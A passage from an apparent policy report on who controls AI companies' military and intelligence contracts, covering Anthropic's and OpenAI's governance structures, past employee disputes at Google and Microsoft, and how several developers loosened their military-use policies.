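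The trustees can remove the directors they elect, but they do not run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management and strategy. A trustee who disliked a defense contract could advise against it or help replace a director, but could not cancel the contract.

The seven Anthropic founders who share control, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, hold a single Class F share through a jointly owned company. The share carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which lets them choose who fills the three board seats that the trust does not. Any four of the seven can determine how the share is voted, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026).

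According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the votes of the founders' share follow the split among public shareholders if most of the founders cannot agree. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow changes to the board after an unpopular contract.

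Other investors have much less say. The public's Class A shares carry the remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which generally have no vote. Both companies also supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so this arrangement limits how much two possible competitors can influence Anthropic's military business.

The trust's independence depends on its members. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors. This protects them from investors who want more military revenue, but also makes it hard for any outside group to replace them if they neglect the job.

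### A disputed vote at Anthropic

Suppose the Pentagon offers Anthropic a large contract with an "all lawful uses" clause, and management asks the board to vote on it. The three directors elected by the founders want to sign. The four elected by the trust vote no because they think the company should keep its red lines.

The contract fails, four votes to three. The founders' 50.1 percent does not help them, because the decision does not go to shareholders and the Class F share has no vote on the trust's seats. They could replace their own three directors, but they would still lose. They could appeal to the trustees, who can remove a director but cannot order one to change a vote. If a supporter replaced one opponent, the contract would pass four to three.

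If the trustees refuse, the founders could try to override them with employees' help. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to use the shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes the matters they vote on as "specified protections".

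An ordinary contract does not appear to be one of those matters, so the founders and employees would probably have to change the trust's powers first and then install directors who favored the deal. This is a slow way to win a vote on one contract, but the trustees might give in if they expected it to succeed. Employees would also have some leverage, since the founders would need their support to loosen the company's limits this way.

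Investors held a similar power before the listing. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis of the company's charter, discusses the "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) was still describing an investor override. Under the arrangement Mowshowitz describes, anyone trying to overrule the trust must persuade founders and staff, who may care less about the lost revenue than outside investors do.

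If the positions were reversed, with the trust's four directors wanting the contract and the founders' three opposing it, the board would approve it by four votes to three. It could tell the chief executive to sign and dismiss him if he refused, even though he is one of the founders. But a board would probably not dismiss a founder over one customer, especially if many of the staff agreed with him.

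Vacant seats can also change the result, because the trust has a working majority only when it fills its seats. One of its four seats was empty in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest, so he could have decided a three-to-three split between the trust's directors and the others.

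The board might never vote on a defense contract. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board, even on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Directors who want the final word on defense contracts should therefore pass a resolution listing which ones need their approval. The list should include amendments, since one could remove a red line from an existing contract.

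The trust has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, which, according to loops, include transferring a sufficiently capable model. Delivering Claude to a classified network might qualify, depending on how the charter defines a transfer. If it did, the trustees would at least learn about the delivery in time to speak to their directors.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company under a memorandum with California's attorney general. The foundation owns 26 percent of the company, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. If the foundation objected to a Pentagon contract, it could replace the directors who approved it and would not need a shareholder vote to do so.

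Many of the same people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the commercial company. A foundation director who approved a contract at the company is unlikely to vote for his own removal. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that directors with both roles would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two foundation directors are more independent of the company. Zico Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

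Kolter chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and stop a model's release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. For routine decisions, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, rather than balancing it against shareholders' returns as they usually would. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

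The commitments do not address military use directly, so whether they apply depends on how OpenAI classifies a decision. The committee would have a strong claim to review a new model trained to refuse fewer military requests, because it could stop the release. Its claim would be weaker if the Pentagon wanted to use an existing model for a new purpose. The directors could count the contract's revenue in its favor if they treated the contract as ordinary business, but not if they treated domestic surveillance as a safety issue. Even then, they could approve the contract if they believed the military work served the mission.

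Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the two attorneys general can take a company to court on the public's behalf. They supervise charities, including OpenAI's foundation. But their agreements with OpenAI may not be permanent. A critic quoted by Fortune said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to modify the terms if its structure made it difficult to go public at a reasonable valuation.

OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power can be hard to use. Its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. A board considering a defense contract therefore needs enough support among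 staff and investors to make its decision last.

### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

The other suppliers have conventional boards with no public benefit duty. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control most of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Together, they could replace directors for either signing or refusing a military contract. Mark Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, where he holds super-voting rights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Meta was not on the Pentagon's May 2026 list of suppliers for classified networks, but it has offered its Llama models to US agencies since 2024.

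Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so investors who wanted to change its defense business through the board would have to persuade holders of a majority of the votes, many of them large funds. The company is incorporated in Washington State, whose courts may consider Delaware decisions but are not bound by them.

SpaceX has both a controlling shareholder and a large existing defense business. Its directors would have to consider that refusing an AI contract could damage relations with a customer that also buys its rocket launches and satellite services. Shareholders may have little recourse, because Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, as high as 3 percent, for anyone bringing a derivative suit. At a company of SpaceX's size, very few investors could meet a 3 percent minimum.

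### Board oversight in the safety frameworks

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) assesses 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each framework on each criterion.

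Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median for risk governance, which includes board oversight, was 20 percent. A company that combined the best practices already in use across the group would have scored 75 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

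These scores measure written commitments, not practice. A company might have an active board committee that its framework does not mention, or an impressive description of a committee that rarely meets. The frameworks also concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a company could score well and still have no process for deciding whether an intelligence agency may use its model to analyze Americans' data.

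By October 2026, Anthropic's board had a safety and risk committee, whose members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. KSL describes the committee's membership but no specific authority over defense contracts. The board uses an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee, which would otherwise consist of independent directors.

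Companies now also have a legal reason to follow their frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish them and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own commitments. But vague language makes violations hard to prove, and regulators have little to enforce if a commitment never mentions military customers.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test, in which each company would name the person who can stop a system, say when that authority took effect, publish a measurable record, and show that someone has used or tested the authority. Under the proposal, a company could classify the content of a decision record but not the fact that the record exists. A board could apply this to defense work by publishing how many contracts it reviewed and how many it changed or refused, without identifying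 the missions. Publishing even these numbers might require the customer's agreement.

### Directors with military or intelligence backgrounds

Several companies have recruited people with inside knowledge of their government customers. OpenAI put Nakasone, the former NSA director, on its board and safety committee. Keith Alexander, who led the NSA before him, joined Amazon's board in 2020. At Anthropic, some of the people with this knowledge sit on the trust. Lichtenberg lists among the trustees Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security.

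Former officials' experience can make oversight much better. If an agency promises to use a model only for foreign intelligence, a former NSA director will know that foreign collection can also pick up Americans' messages, and can ask what rules apply to searching them. A board that lacks this knowledge might accept an executive's assurance that a use is lawful without learning how much the law allows. Former officials may also hold security clearances.

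Past government service can also make a director too trusting of the government customer. When Delaware courts assess a director's independence, they look for a material financial interest or a personal relationship close enough to compromise the director's judgment. Past government service would not normally meet that test, but paid consulting for the platform partner on a contract, or a large holding of that partner's shares, could. It is much harder to prove that a director is reluctant to question former colleagues or assumes that an agency he once led will follow its own rules.

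Federal law only partly addresses board members' ties to the government. It bars retired three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Pentagon for two years, but they may join a contractor's board and vote on its military business during that time. Anthropic's requirement that its trustees be financially disinterested has a similar gap because it covers their financial stake in the company but not their ties to the government.

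A board that excluded former officials would lose more knowledge than it could easily replace. It would be better to have them disclose any advisory work and step aside from decisions about an agency they recently led. The committee reviewing defense contracts should also include someone with experience of civil liberties or of challenging the government in court. Outsiders would still struggle to judge whether these measures worked, because companies rarely publish how individual directors voted.

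## Earlier disputes over defense work at Google and Microsoft

Employees at Google and Microsoft protested military contracts years before the Pentagon began buying large language models. Four disputes are well documented: one over software for analyzing drone video, one over a headset for soldiers, and two over cloud-computing arrangements. In each case, executives announced and defended the company's decision, and no public record shows the directors voting on the contract.

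### Google and Project Maven, 2018

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video with AI. Google joined that year as a subcontractor and supplied software that helped the military detect vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. Executives told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails that reporters later obtained discussed growth to as much as $250 million a year. Google said the software only flagged images for human analysts and was not for offensive use.

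Most employees learned of the work in early 2018. Several thousand signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai published Google's AI principles a week later and said the company would keep working with the military in other areas.

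Alphabet's directors had no visible role in the decision. One of them, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was chairing a Pentagon advisory board on innovation at the time.

Project Maven continued after employees got Google to withdraw. Other contractors took over the work, and the Maven Smart System that Palantir now supplies grew out of it. Google has since returned to military AI, and its Gemini models are available on GenAI.mil.

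### Microsoft's Army headset, 2019

In November 2018 the US Army awarded Microsoft a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view, for soldiers in combat and training. One stated aim was to increase lethality. The following February, more than 100 employees signed a letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology and appoint an independent ethics board. Some engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army was a customer, and the signatories objected that those engineers had expected to help people design buildings and cars.

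Chief executive Satya Nadella refused within days. He said Microsoft would not withhold technology from "institutions that we have elected in democracies to protect the freedoms we enjoy". Brad Smith, the company's president, had argued at more length in 2018 that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, and that a company that walks away loses its influence over how the military uses new tools. Employees who objected could ask to move to other projects.

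This is the companies' main argument for defense work, and it is a strong one. Voters can remove a government but not a technology company's executives. An army also can't easily depend on a supplier that withdraws whenever its staff object. But the argument supports serving an elected government in general, not agreeing to everything one of its agencies wants. A company could supply headsets to an army and still refuse to help it monitor civilians. The argument is also weaker when the people most affected have no vote. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, whose treatment is at issue in the two later disputes, do not vote in Israel's national elections.

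Microsoft kept the headset contract, and in 2021 the Army agreed to a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested the device reported headaches and nausea. In 2025 Anduril, a defense technology company, took over the program from Microsoft, more because of the product's problems than because of the employees' letter.

### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus, from 2021

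In 2021, Israel chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to its ministries and military under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract. That October, several hundred employees of the two companies published an anonymous letter calling on the companies to withdraw. Protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California in April 2024, and Google fired about 50 people. Google said they had disrupted work, and that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

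Later reporting raised doubts about how far Google could enforce such a limit. According to documents that The Intercept described in 2025, Google's staff had warned before the deal that the company would be able to see very little of how Israel used its services. A consultancy that Google hired had recommended withholding machine-learning tools from the Israeli military. In October 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that the contract barred Google and Amazon from suspending service even if an agency broke their usual terms. Google has maintained that its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply.

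If these reports are accurate, managers identified the oversight problem before the company signed, which is when a board has the most influence. Directors could have made approval conditional on a right to suspend service. After signing, they could only have accepted the limits or risked a breach of contract.

Google and Amazon have kept the work. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that both should follow the example Microsoft set in its own dispute over Israel.

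### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

Microsoft's dispute is the only one of the four in which a company cut off services a military customer was already using. The customer was Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit comparable to the NSA, and it used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform.

Reporters had been examining Israel's use of Azure for months before attention turned to Unit 8200. An Associated Press story in Fortune reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had grown nearly 200-fold after Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. The military reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then compare with the output of its own targeting systems.

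In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. Microsoft declined to name the firm, according to Ynet's *Microsoft aided Israel’s hostage rescue, denies tech used to harm civilians*. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms of service.

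Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The reviews covered neither, so the finding of "no evidence" was much narrower than a finding that no misuse had occurred.

Microsoft had exercised closer control over some of its work. In the weeks after the October 7 attack, it gave Israel emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. This suggests the company could review individual military requests when it decided the stakes were high enough.

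On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to a separate area of Azure that Microsoft engineers helped build. Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

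The documents indicated that Microsoft's Dutch data centers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the collection to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

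The investigation was particularly awkward for the board because Nadella, its chairman as well as the chief executive, had met the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, in 2021. According to the leaked records, Nadella called the partnership "critical". Microsoft replied that he had attended for only ten minutes, that the meeting was about cybersecurity, and that the company had not known of any surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the audio files were. If so, people inside the company may have known without headquarters finding out.

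For its second review, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling on August 15 to investigate the new allegations, with technical help from a consulting firm. Six weeks later, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the storage and AI subscriptions involved.

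The investigators did not look at the ministry's data, because Microsoft's privacy commitments ruled that out. They worked from the company's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian and explained that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access. Yet the evidence he described came from Microsoft's own records, which the company had held all along. The May reviewers had looked for harm in Gaza in general, while Covington had a named unit, a type of data and a location to check. A board that commissions a review should therefore ask which records the investigators will search and what they will search for, as well as whether they are independent.

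The Israeli military's assurances were little help. After the investigation appeared, the military told +972 Magazine that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later finding that the defense ministry had been using Azure storage.

**What changed afterward.** Covington's factual findings did not change after September, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which the company published in June 2026. Microsoft committed to the following steps:

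- It would strengthen its review of national security work before signing contracts.
- It would examine how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
- It would periodically revisit its policies, and how it applies them, as a customer's work or the political situation changes.
- It would give employees more guidance on acceptable uses and on when to raise a question with specialists.
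- It would expand the ways employees can report concerns, including through an anonymous channel that it had opened in November 2025.

The step on clearances addresses a problem specific to intelligence work, where an employee with a foreign clearance may know something they cannot legally tell their managers. Microsoft did not explain what it would do about this, and it set almost no deadlines for the other steps.

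Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry, including cloud services and AI translation. It noted public reports that the ministry planned to move the disputed data to a competitor's cloud. The surveillance may therefore have continued without Microsoft's involvement.

The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the military data, and that Microsoft had left staff departures at its Israeli subsidiary out of the report. The report also contains no account of what the board did. The public announcements came from management, since Smith is vice chair and president but not a director. Directors may well have supervised the review in private, but an outsider cannot tell whether independent directors controlled an inquiry that concerned a meeting their chairman had attended.

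### Human rights due diligence

Investors in these disputes often judge companies by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The 31 principles cover governments' duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' access to a remedy. They are not binding law, so a court cannot fine a company for ignoring them, and directors do not breach their duties under corporate law simply by departing from them.

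Under the principles, a company carries out human rights due diligence by assessing how its business might harm people, acting on what it finds, tracking whether the action worked and reporting publicly. The process continues as long as the business does, and it should be more thorough in a war zone. Unlike ordinary risk management, it starts with the danger to other people rather than to the company.

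Under the principles, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help provide a remedy. A company connected to a harm only because a customer misused its product should use whatever influence it has over the customer and consider ending the relationship if that fails, but it is not required to provide the remedy itself.

With cloud computing or AI, it can be hard to tell whether a company contributed to a harm or was merely connected to it. Selling ordinary storage to a defense ministry would usually create only a connection. Helping an intelligence unit design a special system, knowing it would hold intercepted calls, would look much more like contributing. The dispute over what Microsoft's staff knew therefore affects what the company should do for the people whose calls the unit recorded. Microsoft has not said publicly whether it contributed or was only connected.

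Microsoft says its program aligns with the principles, and it commissions outside assessments of some products and countries, but its critics focus on results. Investor Advocates for Social Justice argues in *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* that a company should not need investigative journalists to discover misuse of its technology. The group also criticizes the June report for not discussing remedy or who was accountable inside the company. These criticisms are fair under the principles, although no due diligence program could show Microsoft what customers do on their own servers.

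Some binding laws address some of the same issues. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, according to +972 Magazine. The location of the data also affects which laws apply. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint against Microsoft under the EU's data protection law, which allows large fines.

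### What shareholders asked for

In July 2025, before the Unit 8200 story appeared, 60 Microsoft investors holding about $80 million in shares asked the company to examine how it monitors customers' misuse of AI. Their proposal went to a vote that December. It requested a public report on how effectively Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses customers' use of its AI and cloud products to violate human rights, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. The proposal was advisory and did not ask Microsoft to end any contract.

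Microsoft's directors recommended voting against all six shareholder proposals on the ballot, according to the company's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025). One proposal asked for a report on data centers in countries with poor human rights records, such as Saudi Arabia. The board replied that Microsoft already disclosed how it assessed those risks and sometimes limited its services or customers there.

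A month before the vote, Microsoft told employees about its new reporting channel and a stronger review of contracts. It then sent the message to shareholders as *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025), because the message dealt with the same subject as the due diligence proposal. The timing suggests that the vote gave management a reason to show progress, though Smith had already promised in September to share lessons from the review.

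The due diligence proposal received 26.34 percent of the vote and the data center proposal 27.48 percent, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025). No other outside proposal received more than 13.36 percent. GeekWire reported the results in the context of that summer's protests over Israel. An earlier proposal asking for an independent report on how government customers use Microsoft's technology, including under defense contracts, received 20.43 percent, according to PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology*.

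Every board nominee still won at least 91 percent of the vote, so many investors who wanted the report must also have voted for the board that opposed it. Directors could treat the support for the report as a request for better information, but hardly as a threat to their seats.

Some of the opposition came from outside management. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an affiliated investment adviser, welcomed the proposal's defeat (ADL, 2025). They described the proposal as aligned with the movement to boycott Israel and as singling out one conflict. Its request covered customers generally, but the campaign for it drew heavily on Israel's use of Azure.

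The investors filed the proposal again in 2026, and shareholders are due to vote on December 8. The lead filer, a Catholic religious order, and 55 other shareholders together hold more than $300 million in Microsoft stock, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That is nearly four times the previous year's total, but only about 0.01% of the company. The investors now also cite reports that US immigration authorities have greatly increased their use of Microsoft's cloud. In the proposal, published by IPJC (2026), they also argue that weak due diligence is a financial risk, citing employee opposition, a boycott campaign and the data protection complaint.

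Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so a shareholder proposal could pass if enough investors supported it. The same is broadly true at Amazon, where founder Jeff Bezos holds about a tenth of the shares. Amazon's investors have voted several times on proposals requesting a report on how the company checks what customers do with its technology, but none has passed.

At Alphabet, a proposal that the two founders oppose will fail even if every other shareholder supports it. If the founders cast 51 percent of the votes against a proposal like the one at Microsoft, and everyone else split as Microsoft's shareholders did, it would receive about 13 percent of the vote. A low total at a founder-controlled company may hide considerable support among other investors, so directors should ask for the result without the founders' shares.

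Palantir's founders also hold special voting shares. Sister Susan Francois, whose congregation filed a proposal there for a human rights impact assessment, said that 56 percent of non-insider investors voted for it. If insiders cast half of all votes and opposed the proposal, that support would amount to only 28 percent of the total.

Investors may soon find it harder to get such proposals onto the ballot. In 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed repealing Rule 14a-8, the rule that requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals to a vote. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that has since filed a similar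 one at Oracle (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*).

### Which kinds of pressure worked

Employee protest achieved the most at Google in 2018, when the disputed contract was small and managers feared losing AI researchers who could easily find other jobs. It failed against the much larger headset and Nimbus contracts. Protest also became riskier for employees. In 2025, weeks after the Unit 8200 story appeared, Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests. Investor Advocates for Social Justice argues that the firings looked retaliatory and could discourage staff from reporting abuses internally. A company may have good reason to discipline people who occupy its offices, but a board that relies on employees to report misuse has to consider how other employees will interpret the punishment.

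Press exposure had the clearest effect at Microsoft. Protesters had raised similar concerns for more than a year, and an outside review had found nothing, but the company cut off services within two months of the Guardian's report. EFF credits journalists, workers, civil society groups and public pressure together. That is probably right, since the protests had already made the issue hard to ignore when the leaked documents supplied the details. The protesters got only part of what they wanted. A year after they set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, organizers were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

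Outside review helped once investigators had specific allegations to test, and the shareholder vote probably helped keep the subject on management's agenda. But Microsoft had disabled the services more than two months before shareholders voted, so the vote cannot have caused the withdrawal.

Microsoft also had two advantages that a supplier of AI to the Pentagon may lack. Its terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could present the withdrawal as enforcement of an existing rule. And Microsoft stored the data in its own commercial data centers, where it could see how much storage the customer was using and switch the service off. Anthropic could do neither once Claude Gov was on a classified network. Leaks are a poor substitute for oversight of classified US work, because a source who reveals how an agency uses a model could go to prison.

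## How companies set and revised their limits on military use

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 by enforcing a rule it had already written. An AI developer's equivalent is its usage policy, which it can usually rewrite at any time. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules for military or intelligence customers. OpenAI and Google deleted prohibitions, while Meta and Anthropic kept theirs for the general public and made exceptions for governments.

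### Google drops its list of excluded uses

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, a week after it told employees that it would leave Project Maven. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They included four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an allowance for risky projects whose benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
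- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance tools that break international norms;
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with international law or human rights.

The list was much narrower than a ban on military work. In the same document, Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also allowed for general-purpose tools that an army might use in a strike. Google signed the Nimbus contract with Israel while the list was in force.

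On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles with three broad commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. It dropped the items on weapons and surveillance and kept the other two in a weaker form. In *Responsible AI*, Google undertook to "stay consistent with" principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new text also promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". An employee asked to help build a weapon could previously cite a rule against it, but after the change would have to argue that the risks were too high.

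Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the revision in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security". None of these reasons explains why Google removed its ban on weapons, and the executives did not mention the removal. When the news agency AFP asked about it, a spokesperson referred the agency to the blog post, according to Fortune (2025).

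Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticized the new language as vague in a letter to Google that his office published. The criticism is fair, since it is hard to name a lawful military contract that the new principles would clearly rule out. Google (2026) wrote in a February report that the revised principles continued to guide its work. Three months later, the company was on the Pentagon's list of suppliers for classified networks.

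### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". It still listed developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The Decoder published screenshots of both versions.

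OpenAI gave two reasons for removing its ban on "military" uses. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, first described the change as part of a rewrite meant to produce universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement quoted by Army Technology, a spokesperson said it had been unclear whether the old ban allowed such projects. The second reason is more convincing, but OpenAI could have resolved the ambiguity by adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity and keeping the rest of the ban.

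The Intercept's experts thought the new wording would permit much more than that. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in the safety of autonomous systems, said the wording emphasized legal compliance over safety, and pointed out that much military activity is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought a ban on "weapons" alone could let OpenAI support military operations as long as its product was not part of a weapon. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the remaining language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

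Suchman's prediction has held up well. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril on defenses against drones, and its models now run on classified Pentagon networks. A version of the policy that took effect in October 2025 prohibited national security or intelligence use of OpenAI's services without the company's review and approval. OpenAI had moved from forbidding military work to requiring permission for it, and the policy did not specify who at the company gives that permission.

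### Meta keeps its ban and exempts US agencies

Meta releases its Llama models for anyone to download, under a license that includes an acceptable use policy. For Llama 3, Meta prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, Meta opened Llama to US national security users by making an exception to the ban for US defense agencies and their contractors, as NDTV reported. It did not remove the ban from the policy, and the same words appear in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025.

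Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the announcement. Clegg (2024) argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that American open-source models should become the world standard before Chinese ones did, and that the US government's use of them would serve both security and economic growth. His examples included organizing aircraft maintenance documents and work by Scale AI, a contractor that was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. He did not mention the ban, and he set no limits for the exempt users beyond writing that countries are responsible for using AI ethically and in accordance with international law.

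A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had used Llama 2 to build a chatbot for military tasks, according to GZERO Media. Meta's ban had not stopped them, because anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without Meta's cooperation. In practice, such a ban mostly restricts users who care about violating a license, such as American defense contractors, and Meta exempted those users.

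Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, objected that Meta's decision appeared to violate its own policy. A company can generally waive its license terms for chosen users, so Meta probably broke no law. The objection is stronger as a point about honesty, because someone who reads only the policy would still conclude that Meta forbids military use. In September 2025, Meta extended access to several allied governments in Europe and Asia.

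### Anthropic's exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, allowed exceptions. The company could "tailor use restrictions" in contracts with certain government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract's restrictions and safeguards were adequate to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses. The company left this clause out of the summary it gave users in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*.

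Anthropic was more open about its first exceptions. That same month, it announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. The company kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. It also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a level on the company's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

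The permitted uses then grew. In October 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, from one unnamed source, that Anthropic planned four changes:

- Government customers could use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop, where previously they had used Claude only for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats.
- Claude could make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyze it.
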